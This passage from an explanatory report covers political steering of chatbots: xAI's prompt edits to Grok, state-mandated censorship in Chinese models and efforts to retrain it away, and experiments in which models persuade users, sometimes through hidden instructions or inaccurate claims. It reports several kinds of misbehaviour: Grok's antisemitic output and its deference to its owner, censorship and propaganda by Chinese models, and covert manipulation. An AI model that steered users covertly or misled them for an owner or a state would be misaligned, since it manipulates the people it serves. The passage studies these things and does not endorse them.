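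Members of a congressional task force on antisemitism had similar doubts about xAI's controls. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), they asked what safety tests the company runs before it updates Grok and whether it had followed a different process for the May change.

#### Looking up Musk

Grok 4, the model that sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering, came out the day after the antisemitic posts. Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first try by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

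Willison then had Grok recite its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. He concluded the behaviour was probably unintended, which fits xAI's later explanation.

xAI tried to stop the searches by adding an instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis". The episode shows why a suspicious answer is not enough to infer a hidden instruction, since a model's answers can match its owner's views without anyone telling it to agree. xAI was still responsible for the product.

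### Rerunning the old prompts

The *New York Times* used the published prompts to test how xAI's changes affected Grok's political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Through Grok's API, which lets other software use the model, reporters asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate earlier versions of the chatbot, they attached the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

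By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* says that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

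Some individual answers changed completely:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: could not say "without neutral statistics" | With the 6 July prompt: the left, by number of incidents |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates" |

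According to WUSF (2025), Musk disliked the first answer in the last row and promised to "fix" it by the next morning. Grok then gave an answer in line with his concern about birth rates. Musk had also promised a fix in June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly. Grok's later answer about violence did not refute that statement, because it counted incidents instead of deaths.

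The counts alone are weak evidence of a rightward push. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The dates, the wording of the prompts and Musk's promises make the case much stronger. The *Times* also tested a business version without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. That comparison isolates the effect of the prompt, and the prompt's wording and Musk's statements show its purpose. This evidence of cause and purpose, which a slant score cannot provide, makes this one of the best-documented cases of deliberate steering in an American chatbot.

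However, reporters can rerun only the prompts they have. The published history lacked at least one of the lines that xAI blamed for the events of 8 July, so a reconstruction from published prompts could differ from what users of X saw. The leftward shift on social issues also suggests that a short instruction gives the owner only limited control.

### What had changed by late 2026

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, seems to have stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts. In September 2026, when the company updated other projects on its GitHub page, the collection of Grok prompts still dated from 18 November 2025. The company had released new Grok models in the meantime. It may have used the same prompts for all of them, but that is less likely. A test like the one by the *Times* would be harder to run on the newer versions.

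Grok's political behaviour also varies with the setting. During the November 2025 elections, conservative users complained that it was recommending Democrats. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) shows screenshots in which it picked a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia. A year later, a systematic test found that Grok favoured Republicans. The research studio Convovo told Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 US races, without hedging. It asked each question three times through the companies' APIs, with web search on. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate (92%), while GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%).

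These results can't show that Grok moved right during the year, since the first were screenshots of a chatbot and the second came from a different model under different conditions. They are also weak evidence of what ordinary users get, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the API test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Web pages that a model retrieves become part of the text it works from, just as instructions do. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. This suggests that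 search affected Grok's answers, but because the researchers changed two things at once, search may not explain the whole difference.

Nobody outside the company knows why Grok's searches returned those sources. The cause could be Grok's training, the search engine or an instruction. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed additional instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. Nobody can tell whether those instructions had a political purpose without seeing their text. In other tests in 2026, Grok leaned left more often than right.

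### Two failures, compared

The four questions from the opening section separate the two cases fairly well:

| | Gemini's pictures | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Result aimed at | A range of people when the user specifies none | At various times: protecting Musk and Trump, a claim about South Africa, distrust of the media, "politically incorrect" claims |
| Who chose it | Google | xAI, sometimes after Musk complained; by its own account, individual employees in February and May 2025 |
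| Whether users were told | Google explained the tuning after the pictures caused a scandal | xAI published some prompts from May 2025, but not all the lines it blamed in July |
| Accuracy and equal treatment | False pictures of history, alongside a more varied default | Answers that changed without new evidence, and abuse of Jews |

Google was trying to correct a skew that researchers can measure, so its change was fairness engineering as well as, arguably, steering. Musk's defenders could say the same about Grok, because many tests find a leftward slant in chatbots and xAI says it wants political neutrality. xAI also told Grok 4 to seek sources representing all parties on controversial questions, which supports their case. But a company that wanted only balance would have no reason to shield its owner from criticism, and the other instructions didn't specify where the correction should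 stop.

### Why short instructions overshoot

A one-sentence instruction usually describes the case its author had in mind and leaves out the exceptions, and the model then applies it to everything. Ordinary testing can miss the problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for a historical scene where a diversity rule does harm. A tester who tries 500 random requests has a 61% chance of seeing no such scene, but a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about 1,000 bad pictures. Testers have to look for the exceptions deliberately, by asking for popes and soldiers as well as football players.

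Vague words cause a different kind of error. A developer who writes "politically incorrect" may be thinking of blunt remarks about economics. But a language model has learned the phrase from online text, where it often introduces racist jokes, so it may adopt much more of that style than the developer wanted. This is a plausible explanation for some of Grok's behaviour, though xAI did not test it in its experiments.

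Instructions also combine in ways that are hard to foresee. "Reflect the tone of the post" is harmless in a thread about gardening, but if the model also has permission to offend and the thread is full of hate speech, it becomes an instruction to write hate speech too.

Finally, developers can't reliably control how strongly a prompt affects a model's answers. In preference training, a developer can raise the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but with a prompt they can only reword it and test again, and stronger wording may not have a proportionate effect. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, explicit instructions against discrimination still left gaps of up to 12 points. xAI had similar trouble within a single week of July 2025, when one change to Grok's prompt moved its answers to the left and the next moved them back to the right.

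## Political control required by the state in China

The purpose of steering is clearer for Chinese chatbots than for Grok, because Chinese law requires companies to control political answers and the government publishes the standard for testing them. Researchers can therefore focus on where in the system companies make changes and how those changes affect the answers.

### The law and its pass marks

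Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. It also bans "harming the nation's image", as quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Before launch, a service that can influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

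The Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision on publishing a model's weights, the files of parameters that let anyone run the model on their own computer. The legal duty is therefore clearest for services that people in China use. A company could perhaps publish a less restricted model for foreigners, but it would have to maintain two versions.

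The Measures do not explain how to test a chatbot for socialist values. A national standard does, and it grew out of a technical committee's document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The government issued the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of core socialist values, and sets these pass marks:

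| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
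| Questions it should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% threshold for answers are in the main text. The other thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods, which also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for finding forbidden content.

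A company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China, because the model should answer some questions about the country's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Its answers must also avoid harming the national image. The safest way to meet both demands is probably to train the model to give the official account.

In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow it closely. CSET also finds that China's standards body has become less transparent, so outsiders may learn of revisions late. But there is some evidence of enforcement. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign in which the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and others improved their software for blocking politically sensitive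 content.

### Separating the model from the service

Companies can comply at three stages. They can filter the training data so that it contains little about a forbidden subject. In post-training, they can teach the model to refuse or to give an approved answer. The standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model. In the live service, keyword lists and classifiers check what users type, and the company suspends people who enter forbidden content too often. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by telling the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

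Researchers separate the effects of live filters from those of training by putting the same questions to the hosted service and to the downloaded weights, which carry the effects of the training data and post-training but not the company's filters. *R1dacted* (2025) found that official web chatbots censored many prompts that the local models answered. The difference was especially large for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which censored little when run on a private computer. A hidden system prompt or a different model version on the website could cause part of such a gap, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the filters alone.

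An error message is clearer evidence of a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's API answered some sensitive requests with "Content Exists Risk". *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found a similar block at Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. It tested how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving claims critical of China that also appear in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests involving those claims, which can explain at most 28 of the 64 points, and the rest comes from the model's own behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate fell further, from 96% to 18%, while ten of the 19 models fell by less than 10 points.

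Other evidence also indicates that much of the control is in the weights. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. GLM, a model from China's Zhipu that the French company Mistral offers, gave propaganda or refusals in 64% of its Chinese answers and 47% of its English ones. Because Mistral provides the service, a Chinese company's live filter is an unlikely cause. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and carries over to models trained on its answers.

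Researchers can't tell from a model's weights alone whether the training data or the post-training caused a restriction. They also need the base model for comparison, as in the test where Qwen's answers shifted toward China only after post-training, but companies don't always release it.

### Pan and Xu's comparison

Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones in up to 100 separate conversations per model. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

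| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. BaiChuan's low error rate of 8% may understate how often its answers were inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

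#### Can training data explain the gap?

Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model could avoid them even if no one trained it to. Pan and Xu reasoned that if this were the main cause of Chinese models' censorship, they should censor much more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

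Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people can discuss openly in China. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so weaker technology or different customer tastes are unlikely to explain the whole result. The smaller gap is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation. They had checked that information on these subjects was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so a model trained on censored text would also do better on them.

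The refusals themselves are stronger evidence of deliberate steering. A model trained on too little text about a dissident would be more likely to invent something or answer vaguely than to apologise and decline, which models usually learn to do in post-training. The cause of the inaccurate answers is harder to determine, because the claim about Liu Xiaobo could come from missing data as easily as from a deliberate attempt to mislead.

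The timing also fits the legal explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it is a single model from an academic setting, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. The law makes the government's purpose certain, but it can't show which answers a company changed to comply.

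### From refusals to official answers

By 2026, several Chinese models refused less and repeated the government's position more. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested Alibaba's models on 16 sensitive questions about China. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four of them. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none outright, but scored 5 out of 5 for steering toward the official narrative. Answers to comparable questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, scored about 1. The sample is small, but it shows why refusal rates can mislead, since judging by refusals alone would make the newer Qwen models look completely open.

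Larger tests support the pattern. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of questions to models including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3. DeepSeek still refused often, while most other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. However, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited United Nations documentation. Telling models that they were working for a US company generally made them less favourable to China.

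The German company Aleph Alpha put 967 sensitive questions to six Chinese models in September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17% to 41% of their answers were balanced, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha had an interest in this result because it sells AI to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign systems, but it published its method and sample answers.

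#### The official line without the law

Some models repeat Beijing's positions even though no Chinese law seems to require them to. According to Mendès France, when the French model Mistral Medium was asked in Chinese, it denied in 69 of 70 answers that there were camps in Xinjiang. It denied this in none of its ten answers in French and English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers.

Training data is the most likely explanation. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and showed in a pre-training experiment that state media can have this effect. The effect may also come from training on text written by Chinese models. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 and attributed this to about 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen.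 Those were less than 0.04% of the examples, so that explanation needs experimental testing before anyone relies on it.

A Chinese model that gives the same answer may have learned it in the same way. Evidence of compliance is stronger when the model refuses in several languages, the service returns an error, or the model follows the official line in English too.

### What happened when outsiders retrained the models

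CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that users have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. Several groups outside China have tried to remove the topic restrictions from such models.

Interpretic AI reported the largest change, in a modified Qwen3.8-27B that it released in October 2026. On 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, asked in Chinese, censored answers fell from 86.7% to 3.5%. Hirundo modified Qwen3-Coder and reported that answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own 500 questions. Both companies tested their own products, and by 1 November nobody else seemed to have repeated either test. Interpretic did not disclose which AI model judged the answers, and it warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. For example,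 a model trained without information about Liu Xiaobo could answer questions about him inaccurately after it stops refusing them.

Ozerov found weaker results for earlier modified versions of Qwen. Some endorsed official positions less often than the originals, but the original lean could still reappear. Lingua Sinica reports that a retrained DeepSeek could still give problematic answers on subjects where China's red lines are obvious. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that retrained versions of DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer political questions without losing their reasoning ability. The paper describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned.

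### Anti-discrimination rules in the same standard

Parts of the Chinese standard resemble fairness engineering elsewhere. Nine of the 31 risks it lists are kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. Article 4 of the Interim Measures also requires developers to avoid discrimination when they design and train models. Companies use the same tools for political control and for preventing discrimination, so one keyword list has to cover both subversive and sexist content.

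The standard tests fairness by counting answers that contain forbidden content, whereas a hiring constraint such as equalized odds compares error rates between groups. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination, a model could fail all 50 and lose only about 2.5 points, well within the 10 that the pass mark allows. It could also give men better career advice than women without writing a forbidden sentence.

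Anti-discrimination rules protect people from unequal treatment, while a ban on harming the national image protects the state from criticism, including true criticism. These aims can conflict within one answer. For example, an accurate answer about the detention of Uyghurs would describe the treatment of an ethnic minority, but it could break the rule on the national image. Engineers can often check for unequal treatment by changing a name in the input or comparing error rates between groups.

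The law can require both political control and fairness engineering, since other governments also forbid discrimination, so compulsion does not distinguish the two. Secrecy about the rules does not distinguish them either. Anyone can read the Chinese standard, whereas most American companies keep their instructions to raters private. Users of a Chinese chatbot learn less than readers of the standard do. The standard requires companies to disclose a service's limitations and summarise the models behind it, but its list of required disclosures does not mention the political subjects that the service restricts.

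## What slanted outputs do to the people who read them

A company or government that steers a chatbot's answers may still fail to change what its users think. Researchers have tested this with three kinds of experiment, whose results are easy to confuse. In the first, they tell a model to persuade people. In the second, they give it a political slant without asking it to persuade anyone. In the third, they use commercial models as shipped, with whatever slant they already have. The first kind produces the largest effects but is the least like ordinary use, because chatbots normally have no instruction to persuade.

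### Models told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discuss it with one of 19 models and rate it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 11.8 points toward that side after talking to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 points after GPT-4.5 and 9.1 points after Grok 3. These averages don't show how many people switched sides. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

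The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then sent only the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It brought a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot with a reward model, which developers already use in ordinary preference training.

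#### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The researchers had an AI fact-checker rate 466,769 claims from these conversations, and it judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
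| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive setting combined would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Under those settings, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all settings. A user would therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

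The last row of the table suggests that the inaccurate claims were not what persuaded people, since Llama made more of them when told to but did not become more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author, suspects a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones. Rand also points out that accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out, which a fact-checker would miss.

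#### Arguing for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him.

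The effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in the study. In both countries, people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides ended up about 10 points apart, compared with 2.9 points in the United States. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one chatbot alone moved the average participant by less. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

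Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. That figure comes from comparing each American participant's later change with their immediate change. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups at follow-up gave a lasting effect of 26%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is firmer evidence that some of the change lasts.

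In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Lin and colleagues also relied on an AI fact-checker, which marks down one-sided praise as well as false statements. In their printed examples, it gave both a passage about Harris's honesty and one about Trump's integrity 0 out of 100.

The evidence is mixed on whether a conversation persuades better than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring had a clear advantage over a generic message. Models may already be more persuasive in conversation than trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including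 four world champions.

### Slanted models with no order to persuade

A steered chatbot is more likely to answer questions from one point of view than to campaign openly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how such answers affected 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Hidden text made GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers liberal, conservative or neutral, and the participants knew only that they would be using AI.

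In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it as a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was. The slanted models moved opinions in their own direction in five of eight comparisons with the neutral model. On policies that liberals usually support, people of either party who used the conservative model had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift. The liberal model had no additional effect on those policies, apparently because the neutral model, which usually declines to take sides, had already moved both parties to the left.

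In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and could discuss their plan with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The slanted and neutral models used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different topics. The conservative model's replies, for instance, focused more on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices.

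These are large effects for an average of five messages, but the slant was strong. The researchers had added instructions about specific topics, so their models were more like advocates than most commercial chatbots are. They measured opinions only right after the conversations.

#### Help with writing

A slanted model can also influence people who never ask it for an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their posts and later survey responses shifted towards that side.

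*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons (*Sneaky*, Science News Explores). Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The same suggestions had less effect as static text, so part of the influence seems to come from working the assistant's views into one's own writing. One possible explanation, which *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers without a causal test, is that suggestions that arrive while someone is still deciding what to say can affect which ideas feel natural to pursue next.

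### Models as companies ship them

Most chatbot users encounter whatever slant a model already has, which in the United States is usually a mild lean to the left. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not ask the models to favour either candidate, but all three described Biden more favourably than Trump.

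Before and after five exchanges, the voters divided 100 points between the candidates according to how far they leaned toward each. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead in the sample rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more because even the slightest preference counts as a full vote, so an undecided person who moves from 50 to 51 gives Biden a whole vote but only one more point. The researchers later added a control group of 240 voters who wrote down their political thoughts without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the three models raised Biden's average by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

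A stronger slant did not always have more effect. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, moved undecided voters 7 points toward Biden but Trump supporters less than 1 point. Claude 3 and GPT-4 moved Trump supporters more than 3 points. Some Trump supporters who complained about an obvious left-wing slant ended up supporting Trump more strongly.

Potter and colleagues can't tell which feature of the conversations changed people's minds. Voters might have responded to accurate information that happened to favour Biden. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) provides better evidence that the slant itself matters. In its preregistered experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position.

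### From paid sessions to daily use

The participants in these experiments had a reason to keep reading, and the researchers usually measured their opinions minutes later. Outside an experiment, people can close the window or never raise the subject. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the studies by Hackenburg et al. and Lin et al. differ from a real campaign because participants gave informed consent and were briefed.

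Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to daily use. Before the November 2026 midterms, they recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had used the ordinary version for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with a hidden instruction to argue, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. A second group used the ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group used only the ordinary version.

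Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with the lower end of the confidence interval at about zero. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

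The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even so, 40% of the participants with the altered chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Subjects such as abortion made up only 0.04% of conversations, so the chatbot would have had even fewer chances to bring them up.

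Rarity explains only part of the small effect, because even among people whom the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark probably influences people much less than a full discussion does. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A side experiment on the same platform supports this explanation. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden favourable slant, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

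Short experiments therefore measure what happens when someone has a political conversation, and their results need scaling down to apply to a population. As a rough illustration, suppose 5% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, and 40% of the change lasts until election day. The average voter would then have moved 0.2 points, which could matter in a very close election but is far below the headline figures.

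The field experiment could also understate what a determined company might do. It tested one issue, using a restrained instruction in the system prompt. A company could train its model to persuade, or slant its answers on every political subject. Users sometimes raise those subjects themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about five on these subjects in eight weeks.

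Opportunities for slanted outputs to influence people may also grow. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. Political campaigns can also raise a subject with voters themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that used AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are more relevant to these exchanges than to an ordinary chatbot, if the voter replies.

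### Following biased recommendations at work

Daily use of a model in hiring is different because recruiters see a recommendation every time they open a file. A 2025 University of Washington experiment tested whether people would follow a model that favoured candidates of one race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when given biased recommendations. The 90% figure is a maximum, so it probably overstates how far people follow a typical recommendation.

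People resisted biased AI more in a simpler task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Judging faces is less consequential than choosing an employee, and participants may have been readier to stand by an answer they had already given.

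These two rates give a rough idea of how much of a model's bias would get past a human reviewer. In Rozado's hiring tests, models picked the woman from a pair of candidates 56.9% of the time. A reviewer who accepted 90% of those picks would choose the woman 55.5% of the time. A reviewer who began with no preference and switched in 33% of disagreements with the model would choose the woman 52.3% of the time. In both cases, human review would reduce the bias but not remove it. A recruiter who writes down a choice before seeing the recommendation might be less affected.

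### Whether warnings help

The most commonly proposed remedy is to tell users about the slant. Knowing they are talking to a machine is evidently not enough. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their opinions.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found in experiments on biased writing assistants that warning people about the bias before the task did not reduce its effect on their attitudes, and neither did telling them about it afterwards.

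Fisher and colleagues found something similar without warning participants. 54% of the participants who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This evidence is weaker because the sample was small and the people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI protects people from slanted outputs. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on conservative topics, but other signs of protection in that study were marginal. Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that familiarity with language models made no difference to how far people moved. Trust may matter more than knowledge. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points toward Biden, compared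 with 1.0 for those who did not trust it.

Velez and colleagues cite two more encouraging papers from 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand report that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people. These results might differ from those of the writing experiments because people who expect an argument can prepare to resist it, while people accepting a suggested phrase may not notice that there is anything to resist.

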